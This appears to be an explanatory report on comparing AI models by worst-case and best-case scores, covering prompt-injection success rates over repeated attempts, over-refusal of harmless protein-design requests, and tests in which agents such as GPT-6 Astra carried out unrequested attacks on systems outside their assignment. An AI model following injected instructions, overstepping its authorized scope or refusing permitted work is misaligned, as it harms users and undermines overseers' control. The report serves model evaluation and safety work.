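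The best data on repeated attempts come from tests of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them as if they came from its user. The table gives the attacks' success rates in percent. The last column is calculated from the single-attempt rate, assuming that attempts are independent.

| Model | One attempt | Many attempts | Many, if independent |
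|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2 | 2.0 (15 attempts) | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5 | 5.5 (15 attempts) | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1 | 20.0 (15 attempts) | 37.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 63 (100 attempts) | 99.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8 | 78.6 (200 attempts) | 100.0 |

The first three rows come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 and use the same set of attacks. The other two rows use different tests, so they can't be ranked against the first three. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the Opus 4.5 figures, which are for attacks that the security company Gray Swan chose for their strength. In a public competition with a wider range of attacks, only 0.5% of attempts against the same model succeeded.

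VentureBeat reports the Opus 4.6 figures, which are for operating a computer through its screen. In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts.

Every rate for many attempts is lower than it would be if the attempts were independent. Among the models that faced the same attacks, the gap is largest for GPT-5.6 Sol. A buyer therefore can't calculate the many-attempt rate from the single-attempt rate and has to ask for both.

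A run of failed attacks doesn't prove that a model is safe. The programmer Willison (2026) describes an email assistant running on Opus 4.6 that withstood 6,000 attacks, but he still advises against using such a system where a successful attack could do irreversible damage. If the attacks were independent, 6,000 failures would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Other kinds of attackers might succeed more often.

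### Whether the ranking of models changes

On the attacks in the first three rows, the order of the models is the same after one attempt and after 15. Anthropic also gives 15-attempt rates of 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5, 5.9% for Claude Sonnet 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.8% for GPT-5.5. A single attempt succeeded more often against GPT-5.6 Sol than a series of 15 did against Claude Opus 5.

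Anthropic has an interest in this result, although Gray Swan, AISI and other developers helped to build the test. Anthropic ran its own models without additional safeguards and ran its rivals' models through their public services, which may include such safeguards. This difference would not explain Anthropic's lead, because additional safeguards would help the rivals.

Another test can reverse the order, however. In Anthropic's card, Sol is the safest of the three GPT-5.6 versions, with a 15-attempt rate of 20.0%, compared with 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that Sol was the least safe in OpenAI's own tests, with an average rate of 3.77%, compared with 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna.

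The number of attempts is probably not the whole explanation. An average of 2.94% per attempt would produce at most about 36% within 15 independent attempts, less than Luna's 43.9%. OpenAI's three rates are also within a point of one another, so its test is weak evidence that Luna is the safest.

#### The same models in three kinds of work

Anthropic also tested its models against attackers who adjust their methods based on what works. The attackers had 200 attempts per scenario in coding and computer use, and 10 in web browsing. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The models had extended reasoning switched on and no additional safeguards.

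| Model | Coding | Computer use | Web browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56 (13 of 40) | 0.54 (1 of 14) | 3.70 (11 of 129) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 (7 of 40) | 2.25 (4 of 14) | 0.93 (9 of 129) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45 (8 of 40) | 0.82 (4 of 14) | 29.7 (71 of 129) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03 (23 of 40) | 7.14 (7 of 14) | 31.5 (81 of 129) |

Successful attacks again clustered in the weak scenarios. If every coding scenario had been equally vulnerable, with a success rate of 0.56%, at least one attack on Opus 5 would have succeeded in about 27 of the 40 scenarios instead of 13.

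Counting attempts and counting scenarios can rank two models differently, but in these results the reversals are tiny. In coding, with an added filter on what the model reads, attacks succeeded in a smaller share of attempts against Sonnet 5 than against Opus 5 (0.09% against 0.18%), but they succeeded in five scenarios for Sonnet 5 and four for Opus 5. When Anthropic added the same filter to Mythos 5, the number of scenarios with a successful attack rose from 8 to 11. A filter is unlikely to make a model more vulnerable, so differences of two or three scenarios are probably due to chance.

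The kind of work matters far more. Mythos 5 resisted attacks about as well as Sonnet 5 in coding, but in browsing an attacker succeeded against Mythos 5 in 71 of 129 scenarios and against Sonnet 5 in nine. Anthropic describes the Mythos models as more capable than Sonnet 5, so the more capable model has a much lower worst-case score in browsing. Yet when Anthropic switched on the strongest safeguards it offers for browsing, no attack succeeded against either model in any of the scenarios. On this evidence, a firm that uses those safeguards has little reason to choose Sonnet 5 over Mythos 5, although zero failures in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%.

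Comparing different developers' published rates is harder. VentureBeat notes that Meta publishes results for its separate defence software, which cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75% on a public benchmark. Those figures reflect the software more than any model, and they come from different tasks and attacks.

### Harmful requests answered and harmless ones refused

A model could get a perfect score for refusing harmful requests by refusing everything, or for answering harmless ones by answering everything. Safeguard tests therefore need a minimum score for each.

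Youden's J, a measure from medical testing, combines the two:

J = share of harmful requests refused − share of harmless requests refused.

J is 1 if the model refuses every harmful request and no harmless ones. It is 0 if the model refuses both kinds equally often, for example by refusing everything or nothing. It is negative if the model refuses harmless requests more often than harmful ones.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) used J to compare 19 models on requests for help with protein design. It had 47 sets of three prompts, and the prompts in each set described the same task with different target proteins. The benign version concerned a harmless human protein, the borderline version a protein from a dangerous organism, and the dual-use version a toxin or a protein from an officially restricted organism. In a separate test, the models received 15 requests with a plainly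 harmful aim, which any well-behaved model should refuse.

The table gives refusal rates in percent for seven of the models. The last two columns give J, calculated first with the dual-use prompts as the harmful set and then with the 15 plainly harmful prompts.

| Model | All three versions | Benign | Dual-use | Plainly harmful | J, dual-use | J, plainly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6 | 91.5 | 95.3 | 100.0 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
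| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9 | 76.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0 | 33.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8 | 57.9 | 87.7 | 100.0 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3 | 3.0 | 81.7 | 100.0 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8 | 3.8 | 17.0 | 96.0 | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Kimi K2.6 has the highest refusal rate but hardly distinguishes between the versions. Grok 4.20 has the highest J but ranks only seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use request, so Opus 4.7 could not improve there, but it refused far more benign requests. This raised the overall refusal rate from 75.0% to 90.9%, which someone who saw only that rate might have taken for better protection.

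J depends heavily on which requests count as harmful. Weidener and colleagues calculate it with the dual-use prompts, which have a legitimate research purpose, so a laboratory with permission to study these organisms would want them answered. Using the plainly harmful requests instead raises Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 0.13 to 0.92, making it one of the best models. That change is too large to be a sampling error, even with only fifteen prompts. Gemini answers most dual-use requests and refuses nearly all plainly harmful ones, which may be what such a laboratory needs.

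A model's refusal rate can also depend on the wording of the developer's standing instructions. In a smaller check with five models and four alternative versions of those instructions, refusal rates moved by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Claude models, but by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other three. Those three had refused less than 1% of requests in the main test. A low refusal rate under one set of instructions therefore doesn't reliably predict how a model would behave under another. Nearly all refusals from Anthropic's models gave the same reason, and Weidener and colleagues suspect that they came from a fixed filter, which would also apply to a buyer who uses the model through Anthropic's service.

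#### Weighing the two mistakes

J gives the two mistakes equal weight, which rarely matches their cost. Let h be the share of requests that are harmful, a the cost of answering a harmful request and b the cost of refusing a harmless one. The expected cost per request is

h × a × (share of harmful requests answered) + (1 − h) × b × (share of harmless requests refused).

Ranking models by J gives the same order as ranking them by cost only if h × a equals (1 − h) × b.

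In Anthropic's test of its coding agent, Sonnet 5 refused 92.37% of malicious requests and Opus 5 refused 89.00%. But Sonnet 5 succeeded on only 91.55% of permitted requests, compared with 99.82% for Opus 5. If all the failures on permitted requests were refusals, J is 0.84 for Sonnet 5 and 0.89 for Opus 5, and Sonnet 5 refuses 3.37 more of every hundred malicious requests and 8.27 more of every hundred legitimate ones. If one request in a thousand is malicious, Sonnet 5 is the better choice only if answering a malicious request does at least about 2,450 times as much harm as refusing a legitimate one. That can be true of some cyberattacks but is unlikely for an insurer's claims desk.

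The calculation uses average rates, as if each malicious user asked once. As with the steady and erratic models, the average doesn't show how much a user would gain by asking again. If Opus 5 refuses each prompt 89% of the time, someone who asked ten times would have a 69% chance of getting at least one answer.

### How rankings move when the prompts change

Deniz and colleagues compared the rankings from an existing set of safety tests with those from new prompts on the same subjects. A language model wrote the new prompts from sources such as Wikipedia and a database of AI incidents. Software then selected prompts that were difficult, different from the old ones and likely to separate strong models from weak ones.

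On harmless requests that sound risky, GPT-4o answered more of the new prompts (96.1%) than of the old ones (94.4%), but it fell from third place to ninth among the 14 models in the main results because other models improved more. The top nine models all scored between 96.1% and 100% on the new prompts, so less than four percentage points separated third place from ninth.

The differences on harmful requests are much larger.

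| Model | Old score | Old rank | New score | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 99.3 | 1 | 99.3 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 97.3 | 6 | 68.0 | 12 |
| GPT-5 | 95.6 | 9 | 96.9 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 93.1 | 12 | 55.5 | 13 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.6 | 14 | 99.1 | 3 |

The old and new rankings were almost uncorrelated (Kendall's τ = −0.016), but much of the disagreement came from combining two kinds of test in the old ranking. Seven of the nine old tests measured whether a model refuses, and the other two checked its output for offensive language. A model that refuses produces little text for those two tests to check. When Deniz and colleagues used only the seven refusal tests, τ rose to 0.670.

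Little of the rest is due to chance in how the new prompts were written, because three separately generated sets produced nearly the same ranking (τ of about 0.93). The new scores still don't estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use, because the selection favours prompts on which models disagree.

The new results also show that a high J does not mean a model's answers are accurate. J is the share of harmful prompts handled safely plus the share of harmless prompts answered, minus 100. It is 90.1 for Gemma-3-1B, a very small model, 90.0 for Claude 4.5 and 89.7 for GPT-5. But when Deniz and colleagues tested the models on factual questions, Gemma-3-1B avoided false answers only 46.4% of the time, against more than 90% for the two larger models. J measures how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, so a firm that chose by J alone could pick a model that often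 gives its customers wrong answers.

Rewording can also affect tests of a model's honesty or its tendency to flatter. In 2026, a small team published on an online forum the results of a five-day project with 14 models, three such tests and 26 ways of varying a prompt. The effects were mostly inconsistent between models and tests. Presenting a situation as hypothetical did reliably increase flattery, and in the flattery test, rewording changed nearly every model's score more than repeating the same prompt did. The team used only seven original prompts, so its results are a reason to vary the wording in such tests but can't show which models are sensitive to it. (The grader's own instructions can move safety scores too, as they did on HarmBench.)

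### Models that go beyond their authorization

A model can also break its limits without an attacker. AISI tested this in simulation with an early version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's filters for cyber requests switched off. Astra completed an unrequested attack on systems outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW reported these figures in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026).

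In OpenAI's own results, the order is reversed. OpenAI claims in its safety overview for Astra that the model is much less likely than Sol to take misaligned or destructive actions, such as making unauthorized transactions or circumventing controls. In one of the company's tests, Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Socket, which sells software security, points out in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's launch announcement gave this comparison but left out the less favourable outside results, which were in the system card. OpenAI (2026) notes in the card's change log that it updated some of the alignment tests on 22 September, after the launch.

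One possible reason for the disagreement is that AISI's figures count completed attacks, and a completed attack requires skill as well as a willingness to exceed the assignment:

share of runs with a completed attack = share of runs with an attempt × success rate of attempts.

Astra is a much better attacker than Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that it beat Sol on all three of the company's cyber test suites. On easy tasks against real software and hardware, Astra succeeded 63% of the time and Sol 14%. If attempts in AISI's test succeeded at the same rates, Astra made an attempt in about 46% of runs and Sol in 45%, so the whole gap between Astra's 29.2% and Sol's 6.3% could come from skill. On Irregular's medium tasks, the success rates were 30% and 15%. The same calculation with those rates gives attempts in 97% of runs for Astra and 42% for Sol, which would mean Astra was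 also far more willing to try. Only a count of all attempts, including failed ones, could show which estimate is more accurate.

A firm that gives an agent access to live systems has to care about completed attacks, whatever causes them. In AISI's conditions, Astra has the higher best-case score and the lower worst-case score. In OpenAI's test, Astra also stays within its assignment better than Sol, so that test shows no trade-off. A buyer who keeps OpenAI's filters on can't assume that AISI's rates apply.

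The second case concerns a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope, as Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal. A low score on staying within scope was reportedly enough to stop a planned release. OpenAI went ahead with GPT-6.1 Sol. Showing that OpenAI passed over a more capable model for a more dependable one would require evidence that GPT-6.1 Astra was the more capable of the two, which Irregular's comparison doesn't provide because it covers GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol.

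### Conditions that no user will create

One objection to all of these tests is that they mark a model down for failing under conditions that no real user will create. Anthropic calls its adaptive tests deliberately permissive, because the attacker practises on the test scenarios and gets many attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know the details of a deployment, and they are more likely to be noticed if they try repeatedly. A firm that rejected Opus 5 because an attacker succeeded against it in 13 of 40 coding scenarios might choose a less useful model to guard against an attack it would never face.

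The objection that repeated attempts would warn a firm is weaker for prompt injection, because one hidden instruction on a public web page reaches every agent that reads the page. If the instruction works 0.2% of the time and 10,000 agents read it, about 20 will follow it, and no single firm will see repeated attempts. An attacker can also practise on their own account with the same product.

The tests can also be too lenient. In Anthropic's coding test, the automated attacker had practised on earlier models, so newer models may look safer than they would against an attacker that had practised on them.

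The objection is much stronger for harmless requests. Nobody searches for the wording that makes a model refuse, so the average refusal rate or a low quantile over realistic wordings is a better measure than the single worst wording. Wording still matters to a user who happens to choose one that the model refuses. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) tested models on about 10,000 prompts in groups of close paraphrases. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B, each refused about 4.7% of the prompts.

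For each refused prompt, the team found similar prompts that the model had accepted and calculated how differently the model had processed them. This difference exceeded the team's threshold for 40.88% of Mistral's refusals and 0.40% of Qwen's. These percentages exaggerate the contrast between the models, whose averages were 0.737 and 0.670, because the threshold evidently fell between most of their values. The measure doesn't directly count how often rewording a prompt turns a refusal into an answer, which is what a user would want to know.

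When a model exceeds its assignment, the trigger is often just an incomplete instruction. OpenAI describes another AISI test in which agents had to attack a simulated network and had live internet access for downloading tools. Their instructions named the networks they could attack and several systems they could not, but did not cover how they could use the internet. GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way in. AISI considers the missing instruction a possible cause. The test was arguably unclear, but users leave out rules like this all the time, so a firm that plans to give an agent internet access should test it with instructions as incomplete as the ones its own staff will write.

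## Raising a model's floor before rejecting it

A low worst-case score is a good reason to reject a model only if the deployer can't raise it with reasonable effort. The easiest fix is to find a good prompt and use it every time. Other fixes change the user's request, combine several answers or train the model further. Several of these fixes lower the best-case score, and some lower both scores.

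### Fixing the prompt

A deployer who writes the whole prompt never has to run the model with a bad one. A firm that always uses prompt 1 can ignore the invented model A's floor of 40, as long as the prompt also does well on new questions. This requires a set of marked questions and one round of testing.

The firm has to test again after every model update, because a new version may respond differently to the same prompt. It is unclear how often this happens, but the closest evidence is Cao and colleagues' finding that related Llama-2 models rarely shared a worst wording. The check can be quick. At a score of 90% on 100 questions, the standard error is 3 points, so a fall to 80% would stand out but a fall to 87% might not. If the score has dropped, the firm can retest its shortlist of prompts and choose again.

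Worked examples in the prompt can raise both a model's worst score and its best. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) put four solved examples before each question. Qwen3-8B's worst score rose from 0.191 to 0.469 and its best from 0.640 to 0.769, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how closely an output's wording matches the reference answer. A finished product would probably gain less, because this was the base version of the model, without instruction training, and the examples came from the test data. The examples also make every request longer and more expensive.

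A fixed template doesn't control what users type into it, so an insurer whose customers write their own requests may need a different remedy.

### Rewriting requests, voting and consistency training

Cao and colleagues tried three remedies on RobustAlpacaEval, which has eleven wordings of each of 100 requests.

- In self-refinement, the model first rewrites the request in a way that should lead to a better answer, then answers the rewritten version.
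- In voting, the software runs the model on all eleven wordings side by side. For each next token, it averages the eleven sets of probabilities and chooses from the average.
- In consistency training, the team took a model's answer to one wording and trained the model to give the same answer to another wording. Nobody marked these answers as good or bad.

The table gives the scores of three Llama-2 models after each remedy, with the change in brackets.

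| Remedy | Model | Worst | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-refinement | 7B | 1.05 (−4.37) | 9.48 (−10.04) | 27.38 (−16.16) |
| Self-refinement | 13B | 1.32 (−3.51) | 10.82 (−13.15) | 31.40 (−20.65) |
| Self-refinement | 70B | 1.02 (−8.36) | 15.65 (−13.53) | 49.80 (−5.06) |
| Voting | 7B | 22.35 (+16.93) | 22.35 (+2.83) | 22.35 (−21.19) |
| Voting | 13B | 17.26 (+12.43) | 17.26 (−6.71) | 17.26 (−34.79) |
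| Voting | 70B | 31.36 (+21.98) | 31.36 (+2.18) | 31.36 (−23.50) |
| Consistency training | 7B | 3.89 (−1.53) | 19.31 (−0.21) | 40.27 (−3.27) |
| Consistency training | 13B | 5.99 (+1.16) | 22.09 (−1.88) | 47.78 (−4.27) |
| Consistency training | 70B | 7.99 (−1.39) | 26.44 (−2.74) | 50.15 (−4.71) |

Self-refinement lowered all nine scores. This fits the team's finding that the models could barely distinguish good wordings from bad ones. A standard form that the deployer designs might work better. An insurer, for example, could ask for the policy number, date of loss and question in separate fields, which would remove much of the variation in wording before the model receives the request. The experiments did not test such forms, and some requests won't fit one.

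Voting raised the worst score by 12 to 22 points, but much of that gain follows from the design. All eleven wordings share one vote and get the same answer, so the worst, average and best scores are equal. In deployment, only one wording arrives and the software has to generate the others. Two customers who phrase the same request differently would get different sets of wordings, and perhaps different answers, so the real floor would probably be lower. The average is a better measure of what voting adds. It rose by 2 to 3 points for two models and fell by 6.7 for the third, and every request took eleven runs instead of one.

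Consistency training brought the scores closer together mainly by lowering the best ones. Cao and colleagues suspect that the models overfitted to their own answers, which may be worse than their original training data.

Somewhat newer models gained little more. In *Same Question, Different Words*, Fu and Barez (2025) compared several remedies on the same requests, using models they had first fine-tuned. The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B. They used a different grader from Cao and colleagues, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

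| Method | Worst | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.44 | 15.39 | 47.24 |
| Self-refinement | 1.00 | 6.74 | 28.82 |
| Model picks one of its own four answers | 1.01 | 15.22 | 45.91 |
| Two rounds of four answers, each round using the last | 0.00 | 12.19 | 40.33 |
| Consistency training | 3.09 | 11.64 | 37.76 |
| Latent adversarial paraphrasing | 1.99 | 15.48 | 49.79 |

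Consistency training produced the highest worst score, but it cost 9.5 points at the other end.

Fu and Barez propose latent adversarial paraphrasing, which simulates a bad wording by changing the model's internal state instead of rewriting the request. They had found that a paraphrase tends to hurt performance more the further its internal representation lies from that of the original request, although the correlation was only 0.36. Their training therefore alternates between two steps. The first searches for the largest change to the model's internal state that barely raises its error on the target answer. The second trains the model to produce the target answer despite that change.

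The method requires no extra computation after training, but the evidence that it raises a model's worst score is weak. Llama 3 8B's worst score rose by 0.55 points, or about half of one request in a test of 100. Elsewhere the paper gives a worst score of 4.98 for what appears to be the same model and method, so the difference between two runs may be much larger than the gain. For Mistral 7B, the worst score rose from 0.01 to 1.59 while the best fell from 43.62 to 41.93.

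### When voting amplifies a wrong answer

A simpler kind of voting, called self-consistency, runs the model several times on one prompt and returns the most common answer. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested it on the 198 hard science questions of GPQA Diamond, with at least 64 answers to each question from two small models. A vote over 64 answers was less likely to be right than a single answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama 3 8B. Voting still raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

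Both results can be true because voting amplifies whichever answer is most common. Suppose a test has ten questions. On six of them, the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. On the other four, these shares are reversed.

| | Right with one answer | Right with a vote over 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Six questions where a wrong answer leads | 30% | about 3% |
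| Four questions where the right answer leads | 50% | about 97% |
| Average | 38% | about 41% |

Voting lowers accuracy on six of the ten questions, but the gains on the other four outweigh those losses. It also makes an erratic model more consistent. In this example, voting raises the floor over repeated runs, with the chance of being right twice in a row (pass^2) going from 15% to 38%. It also lowers the ceiling, with the chance of being right at least once in two tries (pass@2) falling from 61% to 44%.

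Whether that is worth 64 times the computation depends on the questions. Qwen's entire gain came from the 47 questions that Bahuguna had explored first, which were easier than the rest. On the remaining 151, its accuracy was 31.8% with or without voting. The percentages of questions that voting hurt include questions where the loss was tiny.

A deployer could try to vote only where it helps, judging by how much the first few answers agree. Bahuguna tested a rule that drew eight answers, returned the most common one if at least three quarters agreed, and otherwise voted over 64. For Qwen, this reduced the number of answers by about a third but left accuracy almost unchanged, at 36.8%. Even when at least three quarters of all Qwen's answers to a question agreed, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time.

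Both models are small and old, but stronger ones also repeat some of their mistakes. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tests GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions with paraphrases, translations, irrelevant additions and other changes. The models answered about nine in ten questions correctly, according to Bahuguna's account. But 60% of their errors had a consistency score of at least 0.8, where 1 means identical answers to every version. Of those errors, 77.7% were the same in every version. By these figures, about 47% of all errors could not be corrected by a vote over the versions. These errors lower the ceiling as well as the floor, because no wording in the set produces the right answer.

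### Training for the worst case

A deployer with access to a model's weights can train it on many wordings. Sadrieh and Štefánik trained four models of up to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets, using several templates for most of them, and tested the models on 11 datasets from other kinds of tasks. Their most reliable method for small models used only one template in each batch, the group of examples used for a single training update. Compared with training on one template per dataset, this method raised the worst score of Llama 3.2 1B from 0.210 to 0.363 and left its best score almost unchanged, but it lowered the worst score of the larger Llama 3.1 8B from 0.519 to 0.493.

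Putting every wording of an example into the same batch further narrowed the gap between the best and worst templates, partly because it lowered the best scores of the two smallest models by 0.02 to 0.03 compared with one template per batch. Those scores may have fallen because different wordings pushed many parameters in opposite directions, 57–64% of them in the two Llama models where this was measured. After every method, the gap averaged over the four models was still at least 40% of the average score.

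Training can also aim at bad answers to an unchanged prompt. In *Beyond High-Entropy Exploration*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a training method called LESS with worst@k, the same measure as HealthBench's worst-at-k. For answers that are simply right or wrong, it equals pass^k. LESS does not optimise this score directly but works as follows:

1. The model writes eight answers to a mathematics problem, and a program marks them.
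2. The software finds stretches of text in which the model was nearly certain of each next token.
3. Training strengthens the stretches that appear only in right answers, weakens those that appear only in wrong ones and ignores those that appear in both.

The table compares LESS with GRPO, the standard reinforcement-learning method it builds on. Scores are in percent, and the last column is the change in average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

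| Model | worst@32, GRPO | worst@32, LESS | Change in worst@32 | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.8 | 12.9 | +6.1 | +3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 13.4 | 21.2 | +7.8 | +1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.3 | 11.1 | +0.8 | +2.0 |

The two specialised mathematics models' worst-case scores improved far more than the general model's, so a firm can't assume the larger gains would carry over to other work. Chen and colleagues tested at a temperature of 0.1, which keeps the answers similar to one another, and a deployment with more randomness would probably have lower worst-case scores. Their main results don't include a best-of-32 score, so the method's effect on best-case scores is unknown. The method requires access to the model's weights and problems that a program can mark, so most buyers of hosted models can't use it.

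### Testing both candidates with the same remedy

A firm that tries a fix only on its favourite model can't tell whether the fix should change its choice, because the rival might have gained just as much. It should apply the same fix to both models, test them on the same questions and wordings, and compare their best-case and worst-case scores again. Sadrieh and Štefánik's results allow this comparison for Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. CoIN, the method in the last row, trains a model to represent equivalent prompts in similar ways.

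| Training | Qwen best | Llama best | Qwen worst | Llama worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template per dataset | 0.753 | 0.730 | 0.416 | 0.519 |
| All templates, shuffled | 0.770 | 0.721 | 0.485 | 0.458 |
| One template per batch | 0.760 | 0.723 | 0.462 | 0.493 |
| CoIN | 0.774 | 0.720 | 0.480 | 0.530 |

With one template per dataset, Qwen has the higher best score and Llama the higher worst score. After shuffled training, Qwen leads on both, but Llama's worst score fell from 0.519 to 0.458, so a firm that preferred Llama would not train it that way. The firm should therefore try the same set of remedies on both models, including no remedy, and keep the version of each that best suits its needs. If it keeps the versions with the highest worst scores, Llama again has the higher worst score, at 0.530 to Qwen's 0.485, and Qwen again has the higher best score, by 0.050.

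The result also depends on the marking method. When Sadrieh and Štefánik marked answers by comparing the likelihoods of the answer options instead, the Llama model trained on one template per dataset had a best score 12 points above Qwen's, and the two models' worst scores were level.

A remedy can also change which of two models has the higher average score. In the experiments of Cao and colleagues, Llama-2-13B led Llama-2-7B by 4.5 points without voting but trailed it by 5.1 points with voting. Leads of this size on 100 requests are weak evidence about which model is better, but a firm that planned to use voting would have no reason to pay for the larger model without testing both.

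The two candidates should also have the same budget. If a model needs eleven runs per request to reach an acceptable floor, the firm should compare it with the best alternative the same money would buy, which may be a single run of a more expensive model.

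## Choosing a model and reporting the choice

A firm that has tested its candidates fairly has a table of scores, with one row per model and one column per condition. The choice is easy if one model leads in every column. Of the two invented models, A scores 90, 70 and 40 under the three prompts and B scores 78, 75 and 72, so neither leads throughout. The firm therefore needs a rule for comparing whole rows, and different rules can favour different models.

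### Decision rules and the main objection to each

The table applies eight rules to A and B. Some of the rules depend on how often each prompt occurs, and here all three prompts are equally common.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest maximum | 90 | 78 | A |
| Highest minimum (Wald) | 40 | 72 | B |
| Equal mix of maximum and minimum (Hurwicz) | 65 | 75 | B |
| Smallest maximum regret (Savage) | 32 | 12 | B |
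| Highest expected value | 66.7 | 75 | B |
| Highest average over the worst two thirds | 55 | 73.5 | B |
| Minimum of 60, then the best average | fails | 75 | B |
| Combined performance score | 0.69 | 0.76 | B |

Choosing the model with the highest maximum suits a deployer who can use the best condition every time, so Mizrahi and colleagues recommend it for a fixed template. If the insurer can fix prompt 1, the other two columns no longer matter and A wins by 90 to 78. Otherwise, it would be choosing a model for a level of performance that many customers never get.

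The statistician Abraham Wald built a theory of decisions in the 1940s around the opposite rule, choosing the option with the best worst case. The rule can be applied without knowing how often each condition occurs. The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that this makes the choice depend entirely on an outcome that may be very unlikely. A model that scored 99, 99 and 71 would lose to B, whose worst score is one point higher, even if hardly any customers used prompt 3.

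Leonid Hurwicz, also an economist, proposed a compromise in 1951. The decision-maker picks a weight α between 0 and 1 and gives each model the score

α × ceiling + (1 − α) × floor.

The Hurwicz rule rates each model by adding α times its best score to (1 − α) times its worst, and picks the model with the highest total. With α at 1 it is the highest-maximum rule, and with α at 0 it is Wald's rule. The formula ignores every score between the best and the worst, so a model with scores of 90, 90 and 40 ties with one that has 90, 40 and 40. The test results don't determine α, which depends on how much risk the decision-maker will accept.

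The statistician Leonard Savage suggested in 1951 comparing each option with the best alternative under the same condition. The regret of choosing model M under condition c is

regret(M, c) = highest score of any candidate under c − s(M, c),

and the rule is to choose the model whose largest regret is smallest. Under prompt 1, B is 12 points behind A. A is 5 points behind B under prompt 2 and 32 behind under prompt 3. The largest regret is therefore 32 for A and 12 for B.

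Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954 that adding an option nobody would choose can change the result of this rule. The next table has three other invented models and two kinds of request.

| | Typed requests | Scanned letters | Largest regret, X and Y only | Largest regret, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 80 | 60 | 8 | 15 |
| Model Y | 70 | 68 | 10 | 10 |
| Model Z | 50 | 75 | | 30 |

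X beats Y when they are the only candidates. Adding Z to the comparison puts Y ahead of X, even though Z comes last and no scores change. A vendor could exploit this by persuading a buyer to include a weak third candidate.

A firm that knows how often each condition occurs can weight the scores by traffic. Christiaan Huygens set out this method, expected value, in 1657 for games of chance. If w(c) is the share of requests that arrive under condition c, then

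expected score = the sum over c of w(c) × s(M, c).

If a share w of requests uses prompt 1 and the rest are split evenly between prompts 2 and 3, A's expected score is 90w + 55(1 − w) and B's is 78w + 73.5(1 − w). A has the higher expected score only if w exceeds 18.5/30.5, or about 61%.

The main objection to using the expected score is that it treats all failures as interchangeable. With 80% of requests under prompt 1 and 10% under each of the others, A's expected score is 83 and B's is 77.1. On 100,000 requests, A fails 17,000 times and B 22,900 times. But A fails 6,000 of the 10,000 requests under prompt 3, compared with 2,800 for B. If the customers who write that way are mostly people with limited English, a firm that chooses A may be treating them much worse than its other customers. Weighting each failure by its cost partly solves this problem. B's failures then cost less in total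 than A's if a failure under prompt 3 costs more than about 2.8 times as much as any other.

Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, can be applied by sorting a model's conditions from worst to best and averaging its scores over the worst fraction q of requests. R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published an efficient way to optimise the measure in 2000. When q is 100%, it equals the expected score, and as q shrinks, it approaches the minimum score. With the same 80/10/10 traffic, the worst fifth of requests gives A an average of 55 and B an average of 73.5. A overtakes B only when q exceeds about 51%. The firm has to choose q, and a small value leaves little evidence, since the worst 5% of 400 test questions is only 20.

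A buyer can also set a minimum acceptable floor, reject every model that falls below it and choose the one with the best average among the rest. The economist Lester Telser proposed a similar rule for traders in the 1950s, limiting the chance of a disastrous loss before maximising average income. Unlike the other seven rules, this one can reject every candidate. With the 80/10/10 traffic, A wins if the minimum is 40 or lower, B wins if it is between 40 and 72, and neither model passes if it is above 72.

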